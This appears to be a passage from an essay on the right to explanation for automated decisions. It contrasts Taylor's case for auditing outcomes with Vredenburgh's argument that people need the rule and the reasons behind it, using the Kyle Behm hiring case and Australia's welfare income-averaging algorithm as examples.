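Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people often want to know more than which factor made the difference. An applicant may learn that a short loan history led to the refusal and still wonder why loan history matters. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might only show that someone comes from a wealthier family. The second basis seems less fair, so the applicant needs to know the reason for the rule to judge it.

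Taylor doubts that automated systems can supply such reasons. It may be impossible to identify which factors made the difference in a complex model, and asking software for its reasons may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. Companies may have reasons for using the software, but they often keep them secret. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

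This is a good argument for auditing outcomes, but it doesn't help much with a single wrong decision. Suppose a lender gets 99% of 100,000 decisions right, with its errors spread evenly across groups. It might pass an audit, but 1,000 people would still have the wrong decision. Each of them needs to know what the lender recorded and which rule it applied. Taylor acknowledges that it isn't yet clear how information about outcomes would protect individual autonomy, which includes people's ability to act on a decision about them.

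Kate Vredenburgh had already answered a similar proposal, that evidence of unfairness (from audits, for example) is enough, in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that his result was "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that applicants without a lawyer in the family would have known anything was wrong. They would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

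Vredenburgh therefore thinks an explanation should include the rule and the reasons for it. The operator needn't describe every calculation, because a general statement of the rule is often enough to expose a mistake. For example, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who had earned all their money in a few months could see from that rule alone why it had got their case wrong. Vredenburgh also proposes giving people free access to experts who can explain decisions, so that they don't have to depend on the operator.

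Even the informative notice falls short of this standard, because it doesn't include the reason a year at the same address is worth five points. But the lender's staff chose that rule, or chose to keep it after software suggested it. They can explain their choice even if there was no reason behind the software's suggestion, and a law can require them to.
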